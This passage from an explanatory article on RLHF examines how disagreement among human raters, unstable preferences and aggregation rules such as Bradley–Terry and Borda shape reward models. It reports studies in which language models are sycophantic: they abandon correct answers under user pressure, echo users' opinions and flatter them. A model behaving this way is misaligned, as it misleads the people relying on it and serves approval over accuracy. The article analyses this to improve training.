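| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this tendency is harmless, since raters should prefer an answer that confirms a correct fact. But when the user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think representative pools of raters might capture more of the preference against undeserved agreement, but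 the comparison can't establish this because the three datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to raters.

They also found a larger effect that involves no rater. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 finished models.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They used three families of models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy after each stage. They measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice. Across the nine combinations of measure and family, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and made no difference in one.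 Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. In the SmolLM3 family, the rate of echoing opinions rose from 71.4% to 91.8% during instruction tuning and was unchanged after preference training.

All three families used DPO or a similar method, so the result may not carry over to training against a reward model, and small open models may not represent commercial ones. Still, the result fits the earlier work better than the paper's title suggests. Sharma and colleagues also saw sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, and found that some forms of it then increased. They argued that a good reward model should have trained it out. On the evidence so far, raters' judgements add a little sycophancy in some cases and often fail to remove the sycophancy that earlier training produced.

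### Raters with no settled preference

A rater can read carefully, resist flattery and still have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers have spent years on how to combine raters' preferences without asking whether raters' answers are preferences at all. They draw on two findings from research on surveys and decisions.

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when researchers asked the same people the same political question months apart, their two sets of answers were often barely related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Offering "I don't know" as an option greatly changes the distribution of answers.

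A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others showed that these preferences depend on how the question is asked. People may choose A over B and then give B the higher score. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, which mean the same thing. Constructed preferences still carry some information. If a rater would choose A in three-quarters of the situations in which the question might come up, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can defensibly train on this as a weak preference. But a developer can't tell from a single choice whether the rater has such a preference, is guessing, or is reacting to the wording.

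A developer can tell them apart by asking the same person again. It can repeat an item later, reword it, or show the two answers in the opposite order. It can also check whether a rater takes a coherent position across several questions about the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to existing data.

The repeated items came from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers during conversations on a 100-point scale. Among 683 candidate pairs, 136 were cases where one person had scored answers to near-identical prompts at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of the 136 also had identical answers, and only 44 of those had answers from the same model, so these 44 are the only clean repeats. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54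 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes in doing the task and 1 as a real but unsettled view. They decided partly by whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, so it's unsurprising that they classed every inconsistency over a greeting as a non-attitude. Because they selected the 44 for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

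To test the effect of rewording, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One researcher judged that three pairs of prompts, a small sample, asked for the same thing in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

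Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract question, and they expect many RLHF judgements to rest on stable preferences, particularly where one answer is clearly better. Their evidence comes from scores, while most RLHF uses choices between answers. Someone who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may still choose it over a rude reply on both days. The concern about unstable preferences is greatest for questions about harm, politics and tact, where both answers may be reasonable.

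### Does filtering out inconsistent raters remove noise?

The paper claims that dropping the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves the average rating by over 13 points, but both figures need careful interpretation.

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers needed another measure of inconsistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

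inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

A ratio of 0 means the rater gives everything in a theme the same score, and a ratio of 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. If the two halves rated equally many prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half that gap, about 6.6 points.

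The 18.6% is harder to trace. The appendix describes a simulation that drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Compared with using all raters, drawing the five only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half flipped 11. If the 18.6% combines the two, there were about 150 prompts, and keeping only the more consistent raters flipped the verdict on about 11% of them. Samples of five would also flip some close verdicts by chance.

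A larger problem is that the ratio can penalise careful raters. Suppose five prompts are about weapons and five are about privacy. Anna gives every weapons prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 30. Ben gives 90 to any prompt that asks for instructions and 30 to any that asks for background, whatever the theme. Both follow a clear rule and would give the same scores next month. Anna's ratio is 0 and Ben's is close to 1, so the filter keeps Anna and drops Ben, even though he paid more attention to what each prompt asked for.

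Inconsistent raters' leniency doesn't settle whether the filter removes noise or people like Ben. If they are more permissive because they distinguish mild requests from dangerous ones, the filter removes a point of view. But random scores average about 50, so if attentive raters average more than that, carelessness would look like leniency too. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against carelessness by pointing out that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. They also found that age, education, income, politics and religion barely predicted a rater's ratio, so the filter probably doesn't remove a recognisable social group. It could still remove an outlook found across all groups. They leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

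Repeating items would be a fairer test than OpenAI's agreement test because it compares raters with themselves. Ben would pass it, and so would anyone with an unusual but settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5–8% of each rater's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that the cheapest version would add about 5% to the cost.

### One word, several meanings

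Repeat tests can't detect a rater who consistently answers a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Shown the two replies to the person panicking about a presentation, the first rater might choose the blunt one and the second the warm one, even if they agree about what the person needs to know and how upset the person is. Each would make the same choice next week. Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

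Bai and colleagues deliberately let the raters for Anthropic's first assistants decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so raters could interpret the words differently. To find such differences, a developer has to interview raters about how they made their choices, or test statistically whether groups who agree on most items split on a particular one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad words with narrower questions, such as whether an answer is accurate and whether it is complete. If raters want different things, a developer might offer them different models, but if they only read the guidelines differently, it should rewrite the guidelines.

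### Which faults a wider pool can mend

Adding raters does not make a vague criterion clearer; it only adds more ways of reading it. A developer who looks into the disagreement may notice the vagueness, but otherwise the score becomes harder to interpret.

When preferences are unsettled, adding raters helps if a change in wording raises some raters' scores and lowers others'. One of the reworded pairs in PluriHarms asked how to look for weaknesses in an app. About 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Most of the raters who reacted to the wording moved their scores in the same direction, so averaging 91 people did not remove the difference.

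Adding raters catches more errors only if they don't all miss the same ones. The 27% detection rate that Saunders and colleagues measured fits two extreme cases. If each rater independently has a 27% chance of spotting any flaw, at least one of five raters will spot it 79% of the time. If instead 27% of the flaws are obvious to everyone and the rest are invisible to everyone, five raters will find no more than one does. Choosing raters who know different things moves a developer towards the first case.

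Even then, the developer has to use what the one observant rater saw. In that first case, three or more of the five raters will spot the flaw only 13% of the time, so a majority vote does worse than a single rater. Raters would need to write down the flaws they find so that others can check them, as the raters in the experiment did.

Adding raters can do harm when wrong answers are persuasive. Before training, raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted 41% of the wrong answers in the first row of the table. If five such raters judged independently and the majority decided, they would accept 33%. After training, raters accepted 65%, and a majority of five would accept 77%. When most raters would accept a wrong answer, adding similar raters makes the wrong verdict more likely. New raters help only if they are less likely to be fooled, for instance because they know the subject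 or have time to check. If nobody in the pool can tell that an answer is wrong, the developer needs a different kind of check, such as the model-written criticisms that Saunders and colleagues gave their raters. Even with those, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

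## How often raters disagree, and why

The agreement rates in the early RLHF papers range from 63% at Anthropic to 77% among OpenAI's unscreened raters. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 63% is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and 77% is slightly more than halfway.

One rate can hide very different kinds of disagreement. Each of these three invented pools would agree 73% of the time:

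- Every comparison is mildly contested, with each rater having an 84% chance of choosing the more popular answer.
- All raters agree on 46% of the comparisons and toss a coin on the other 54%.
- All raters are careful and consistent, but 16% of them always want the opposite of what the rest want.

A developer loses nothing by ignoring the random judgements in the second pool, but in the third pool the same raters are outvoted every time. To tell the pools apart, a developer needs many judgements of the same item and a record of who made each one.

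### Datasets built to record disagreement

Researchers at Google and two British universities built a dataset with far more raters per item than the usual three to five. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the larger part, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the smaller part, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters from 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity.

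Raters in the smaller part answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater said yes to any of them, the researchers counted the conversation as unsafe for that rater. They removed 19 raters for poor work. The remaining 104 judged conversations safe just over 60% of the time, unsafe 33% of the time and unclear 6% of the time.

An in-house safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five other experts checked the label. The expert's label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. On 30%, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% the reverse happened. These experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied the company's policy more strictly, or noticed risks that the crowd missed, but the labels alone don't show which.

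Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) covered more countries in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and let people choose what to talk about. They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they live. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset holds 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

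Before the conversations, participants rated how much various qualities mattered in an AI model. On a 100-point scale, factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with a standard deviation of 14 to 16. Sharing the participant's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. People largely agreed that answers should be correct and readable, but disagreed about whether a model's values should match their own.

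PRISM has no agreement rate on shared items because participants wrote their own prompts. The closest substitute is a search for near-identical prompts, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven irreligious people asked. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

In the US sample, the best-liked model received the top score in 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared. Random choice among four answers would give 25%, so people shared some preferences, but more often than not they preferred another model to the favourite. Rankings also shifted by region. Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose seven places among participants from Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven among those from Asia. Some of that movement is probably chance, since random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different winners.

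### When the answers are too alike

Raters' choices can reveal a disagreement only if the answers they compare differ on that point. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, raters have to choose between two of them, and the developer learns nothing about this difference in preference.

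To find out how common this is, the researchers at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using a nationally representative sample in each country. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them, with four answers to each. Two answers took opposite sides on some value, one was balanced, and one was the standard reply from Meta's open model Llama 3.3.

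The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. The researchers scored each person on both dimensions by the answers that person chose. They also gave the same prompts to 21 current models, a different set from PRISM's, and used GPT-4o to score the replies.

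People's scores spread widely around the balanced middle in all five countries. When the models answered in English, almost all of their scores fell in the corner for reason and autonomy. Only 41% of people's scores lay within the models' range. The other 59% leaned further towards tradition or security than any of the 21 models did.

Some of the spread among people is noise. Each participant saw only about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, and the researchers left out the cases where someone chose the standard Llama reply, so each person's average varies more than a model's average over the whole set. The GPT-4o scorer also matched the intended labels only 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. But noise doesn't explain why people's averages centre on the middle while every model's average falls to one side of it.

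Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, varies the wording of its answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that it did not steadily widen the range of values. On average, a set of four answers to a prompt included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. If that rate were the same for every prompt, each answer would have about a 4% chance of being traditional, and about 8% of pairs would offer a choice between a traditional and a non-traditional reply. Sampling from several models adds little variety if they all favor the same values.

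The researchers found a simple remedy. They told one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply, so it could make each answer differ from the earlier ones. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by raters in the same five countries.

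The agreement rates in the early papers may show little about conflicts of values. Most of the answers came from one model or a few closely related ones, so raters seldom saw two answers that differed in much besides wording, length, accuracy and tone. They probably disagreed mainly over those things.

### Four causes of disagreement

Two raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake, they understood the prompt differently, they read the criterion differently, or they want different things. Each cause shows up differently in the data and needs to be handled differently.

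| Cause | How to recognise it | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Raters change their verdict when the item comes back; some work very fast or give every item the same label | Repeated items, slower work, replacing careless raters, several raters per item |
| Unclear prompt | Disagreement gathers on particular prompts; raters' explanations describe different requests | Adding context, rewriting the prompt or dropping it |
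| Different readings of a criterion | Disagreement gathers on one question across many prompts, and each rater answers it consistently | Narrower questions, with examples |
| Different values | The same people take the same side across related prompts, and still do after agreeing on what the prompt and criterion mean | A decision about how to combine or separately serve conflicting views |

Slips are the easiest to detect. The DICES researchers counted how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time of two minutes per conversation, and looked for raters who gave every conversation the same label. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analysed both parts of the data, describes a third warning sign, an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters. Any agreement test can also flag careful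 people with rare opinions, though the researchers read each suspect's answers before removing anyone. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from error still needs work.

Disagreement caused by an unclear prompt can look like a cultural disagreement. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. The researchers treat the two dates as rival historical frames, and the choice may well matter to someone from Sabah. But the question is also ambiguous. An answer that explained both dates could satisfy both sides, whereas a fuller answer would not settle a dispute over whether abortion is wrong.

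Criteria can be ambiguous in the same way. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that a criterion may have several valid readings, so one rater may find more than one rating reasonable. For example, the DICES question on political affiliation covered engaging in or downplaying any controversial topic. A rater could apply that to any mention of abortion or only to an answer that took a side, so two raters with identical politics might disagree.

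A developer can attribute a disagreement to different values only after ruling out the other explanations, so this cause takes the most work to establish. Once repeated items have ruled out slips, the developer can ask both raters for their reasons, clarify anything they understood differently and ask them to rate the item again. Raters in Community Alignment explained their choice in 44% of cases, which gives a developer reasons for much of that dataset that preference scores alone wouldn't provide.

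### Testing for distinct cultural views in Malaysia

The disagreement figure from the Malaysian study is easy to overinterpret. Chua and colleagues argue that RLHF discards acceptable answers because it looks for a single best one. They had a model write prompts on topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, then had three models each write one answer to each prompt. Three participants judged the answers to each prompt, marking each answer as acceptable or not and giving a short reason. They could accept all three answers or none.

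After filtering, the data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers won a majority. The researchers call the runners-up a "hidden consensus" and suggest they reflect different cultural, historical or regional frames.

Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, which is 65%. Suppose that every judgement were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, so that neither the answer nor the participant's background made any difference. The expected result follows in two steps:

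1. An answer wins a majority if two or three of its three judges accept it. The probability is 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ = 0.717.
2. A prompt counts if two or three of its three answers win a majority. The probability is 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 + 0.717³ = 0.805.

Independent draws would therefore put about 80% of prompts in the "hidden consensus" group, and the study found 79%. The same calculation comes close to most of the study's other counts.

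| | Observed | Expected from independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or three majority-accepted answers | 85 | 86 |
| Prompts with one | 21 | 18 |
| Prompts with none | 1 | 2 |
| Prompts with at least two unanimously accepted answers | 23 | 20 |
| Times a participant accepted all three answers | 85 | 88 |
| Times a participant accepted two | 140 | 142 |
| Times a participant accepted one | 90 | 77 |
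| Times a participant accepted none | 6 | 14 |

Participants were surely not guessing, and the clearest sign is that they rarely rejected all three answers. But if most answers were decent and each person accepted a decent answer about two-thirds of the time for their own reasons, the 79% would appear even without cultural differences between participants.

Chua and colleagues anticipate the objection that some people accept everything. They found no link between how many answers a participant accepted and how often those answers also won a majority (a correlation of −0.09). No link would be expected either if participants judged answers independently of one another. An answer that one participant accepts wins a majority unless both of the others reject it, so its chance of winning is 88% however many answers that participant accepts.

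The paper also reports that when one winner was chosen for each prompt, the answer in position A looked dominant, with 57 wins against 36 for B and 14 for C, although B had the most acceptances overall. But 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place, and the paper describes its tie-breaking rule only as arbitrary. If the analysis broke each tie in favor of the answer listed first, independent draws would produce about 56 wins for A, 31 for B and 19 for C, so A's apparent dominance may come mostly from the order of the letters.

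The written reasons are better evidence, because random acceptance wouldn't produce coherent ones. The researchers give four examples. In one, participants accepted an answer that treated a village proverb as a gentle invitation into local culture rather than an insult. In another, about using Malay in a private company, they valued an explanation of the tension between national identity and office habits. In a third, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, they liked an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations and offered realistic options.

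These reasons show that participants read the answers and could say what was good about them, but not that people with different backgrounds wanted different answers. In all four examples, all three participants accepted the winning answer and two of them also accepted the runner-up. The researchers also picked the examples and summarised the reasons themselves. Some of the reasons, such as realistic options, would apply to an answer in any country.

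To find distinct cultural views, a study would have to check whether the answers people accept depend on their background, for instance whether people from Sabah accept the 1963 answer more often than people from the peninsula. This study can't check that, because it assigned prompts to participants at random and some demographic groups contained one person. The Merdeka Center's 2024 survey of young Malaysians, which the paper cites, is better evidence that such divisions exist. In that survey, 49% favoured keeping privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous groups, and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among young Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of young people in East Malaysia supported equal treatment.

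Participants in the study accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. If developers forced a choice between two such answers, they would record one as the winner and the other as the loser, even though the person was content with both.

### How much background explains

Homan and colleagues used the DICES data to test more directly whether disagreement follows social groups. They fitted statistical models to about 101,000 ratings by 252 people. The simplest model, with only the rater and the conversation as predictors, accounted for 59% of the variation in safety ratings. Adding race or ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised that to 60%. The rise is small because the simplest model already had a separate term for each rater, which absorbs any steady difference between groups.

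Without the individual terms, the added factors in the fuller model account for 28% of the variation, or 30% if the effects of the other factors can differ by race or ethnicity. Both percentages are too high as estimates of what demographic traits explain, because they include the phase of data collection. Phase was associated with the largest differences in the analysis, and the last phase used different conversations as well as different raters. The paper doesn't report a share for the demographic traits alone.

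Race or ethnicity did not clearly predict ratings when other traits were held constant, and neither did gender, but some combinations did. The model estimated that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to report a problem. Age predicted ratings more clearly, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to its text, older raters gave fewer safe ratings, but according to a graph caption, unsafe ratings fall with age. The groups are also small, with only 10 Indigenous raters, for example.

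Averages across all conversations can hide large differences on a few of them. In one conversation, a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait for them. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. They chose this conversation from 1,340 as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. Still, it gives developers a reason not to dismiss the mix of raters as unimportant just because race has a weak effect overall.

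Recruiting by demographic group is an imprecise way to get a range of opinions, because people in the same group often disagree. A pool balanced on age and race might still consist largely of people with similar politics. Asking raters about their views as well, as PRISM did with its survey, lets a developer check the range of opinions more directly.

### How many raters each item needs

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between rating many items with few raters each and rating fewer items with many raters each. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people trying one meal each would give a better overall impression of the restaurant, while 20 people all trying the same 50 meals would show more about particular dishes.

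The study behind their article is *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. It concerns data for testing models, not for training reward models. The researchers simulated human ratings with the patterns found in five real datasets, including DICES, and simulated two AI models, one that answered exactly as the human population did and one whose answers contained some noise. The first model is better by design, so a good test should detect that. They repeated the comparison 1,000 times for each combination of total ratings and raters per item.

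The best number of raters per item depended on what the test measured. If it checked only whether a model matched the majority verdict, one rater usually worked best, and money was better spent on more items. If it compared the full spread of human ratings with the model's, the best number was almost always more than 10. The usual three to five raters suited neither purpose especially well. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough on at least one measure.

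Some of the designs that did best in the simulations would be odd in practice. For DICES, the smallest reliable test of the full spread used 500 ratings with 80 raters per conversation, or about six conversations. That works in a simulation where all conversations come from the same statistical pattern, but six real conversations couldn't cover race, politics and medical advice. The advantage of more raters also depends on the statistic. It appears when testing whether the difference between the two models is statistically significant, but for DICES, seven raters per conversation gave the narrowest range of uncertainty around that difference. Pandita and colleagues say they couldn't afford to check the results by collecting new ratings.

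The simulation also treated every rating as if it came from a new person, while real raters judge many items and bring the same habits to each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by drawing repeatedly from real ratings and tracking who gave them. On two measures of the full spread of ratings in DICES, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100, the highest number tested. In a dataset of social media comments where the same people rated batches of 20, the test of majority accuracy needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

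Small panels of raters can miss minority views. If 15% of the population holds a view, the chance that a randomly chosen panel includes nobody who holds it is 61% with three raters, 44% with five, 20% with ten and 4% with 20. Comparing groups takes even more raters. The gap between Black and White raters over the lynching tree was measured with 23 people in one group and 25 in the other, whereas ten raters spread evenly over five groups would give only two in each.

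Not every item in the training data needs this many raters. A reward model that predicts the average choice, much like the test of majority accuracy, probably gains more from a new prompt than from another opinion on an old one. But a developer who wants to know where people disagree, and whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted, needs some items that many raters have judged. Community Alignment takes this mixed approach, with at least 10 raters on more than 2,500 of its sets of answers. For InstructGPT, nine extra raters on 1,000 of the roughly 33,000 ranked prompts would have added 9,000 rankings, about 27% more.

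## How conflicting judgements become one reward

Repeated items and clearer guidelines can remove some disagreement between raters. The rest goes into the reward model, which has to give each answer a single score. Aggregation is the rule that turns many raters' judgements into one training signal. In standard RLHF nobody has to choose that rule deliberately, because it follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, the particular answers raters happen to compare, and β, the weight on the KL penalty.

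### How a 70% preference becomes near-certainty

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The other 30% still affect the scores, because a unanimous verdict would produce a much larger gap. When the developer then trains the language model against the score, the minority's influence depends on β. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving A are the raters' odds, 7 to 3, raised to the power 1/β. It gives A 70% of the time when β is 1, but when β is 0.1 the odds are about 4,800 to 1 and it gives A 99.98% of the time.

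| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model practically ignores the minority. They stress that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better raters would not prevent it. A developer who takes a majority vote first and trains only on the winners removes the minority's judgements before training begins. The majority's choice then wins every comparison in the data, and the reward model can't distinguish a 70% preference from a unanimous one.

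Like a small β, the starting model can make the trained model's answers differ from the raters' preferences, because the trained model's odds include the starting model's odds as a factor. If the starting model gives B 99 times as often as A, then with β at 1 the trained model gives A only 2.3% of the time, although 70% of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model often gave one answer in the pair an overwhelmingly higher probability than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so 20 extra words with a 50% chance each make an answer about a million times less likely.

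Odds between two exact texts overstate the problem, because a user who wants a religious reply would accept any of thousands of wordings. The starting model's chance of giving any reply of that kind matters more, but it can also be low. Assuming the same rate for every prompt, the models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave a traditional answer roughly 4% of the time. If raters were evenly split between traditional and other answers, the score gap would be zero, and the trained model would still give a traditional answer 4% of the time at any value of β. With β at 1, the model would give traditional answers half the time only if 96% of raters preferred them.

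In the Malaysian study, most prompts had more than one answer that a majority accepted. Chua and colleagues argue that a single score can't separate an invalid runner-up from a valid one. They are right, since an answer that 30% of people accept would get the same score whether it was a common mistake or the right answer for a minority. But they also assume that the system keeps only the top answer, and RLHF does this only when β is close to zero. If two answers win equally often, they get equal scores, and training preserves the starting model's ratio between them.

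### When the majority's favourite loses

With three or more answers, RLHF may not favour the majority's top choice, although collapse suggests that it always does. Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Raters see each pair equally often and always choose according to their ranking.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score (A set to 0) |
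|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. The fitted scores predict that 58% of raters would choose B over A. No set of three scores can reproduce all three win rates, so the fit is a compromise, and B's unanimous win over C affects it more than B's loss to A. With β at 0.1 and all three answers equally likely at the start, the trained model would give B about 95% of the time.

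Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this holds in general. When raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The proof covers any "hidden context", their term for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions the rater was following.

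B may be the right choice. It is everyone's first or second preference, while A is the last choice of 40%. If everybody values their second choice exactly halfway between their first and their last, each answer's average benefit equals its win rate, and B is best. If the majority instead gets only a tenth as much from B as from A, A's average benefit is 0.6 and B's is 0.46. Raters would make the same comparisons in both cases.

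The result also depends on C, an answer that nobody ranks first. If raters never saw C, A would score higher than B. The scores also depend on how often each pair is compared. If half of all comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, A and B get the same score. If more than half are between A and B, A scores higher. A developer can therefore reverse the ranking unintentionally by changing how the answers are sampled, even though the raters' preferences stay the same.

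Raters who understand this could exploit it. If just over a third of the majority pretended to rank C above B, B's average win rate would drop below 60% and A would score highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which theorists already knew from elections that use the Borda count. Paid raters seldom know what others prefer and have little reason to care which answer wins, so the risk is probably greater with raters who have a stake in the outcome.

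### When Arrow's theorem applies

C's influence over the contest between A and B is an example of a wider difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into one collective ranking can always meet these conditions:

- If everyone ranks X above Y, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
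- No single person's ranking decides the outcome regardless of everyone else's.

The theorem applies to a reward model when raters' choices show only the order of their preferences, raters may hold any combination of rankings, and the developer wants one ranking of three or more answers. In that case, the Borda count breaks the condition about X and Y. With only two answers, a majority vote meets all three of the theorem's conditions. The theorem also doesn't apply if the possible disagreements are limited, for instance if people differ only in their ideal answer length and prefer whichever length is closest to it. It doesn't apply either if the developer can measure how strongly people feel on a common scale, or can give different people different answers. Most of the proposed remedies do one of these last two things.

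### Strong preferences and mild ones

Suppose that giving an answer, rather than leaving it out, benefits 70% of people by 1 unit each and harms the other 30% by 10. The average effect is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 units. If each person chooses the option that is better for them, the answer still wins 70% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it above the alternative.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families, so most feedback favours leaving out information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. After training on this feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

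A developer could ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings by ordinary least squares converges on the average benefit, whatever the hidden context. But people use rating scales differently, and a rater who wants more influence can exaggerate. The researchers also warn that following the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A small group that cared intensely about getting a harmful answer would then have extra influence.

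Standard RLHF works better when disagreement has no pattern. If raters' tastes vary in the same way around every answer's average, the fitted scores put the answers in the right order. The Pell Grant example breaks this assumption because one group feels strongly about one kind of content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when each person simply picks their preferred answer, no method can always recover the order of average benefits, however many comparisons the developer collects.

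Real raters are less consistent than that, and their inconsistency carries some information about how much they care, because people waver over small differences but not over large ones. If the people in the first example choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, those who gain 1 pick the answer 73% of the time, and those who lose 10 almost never pick it. The answer then wins only 51% of comparisons. If preferences had half as much effect on choices, it would win 44%, and the reward model would correctly score it below the alternative.

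### How much benefit comparisons can lose

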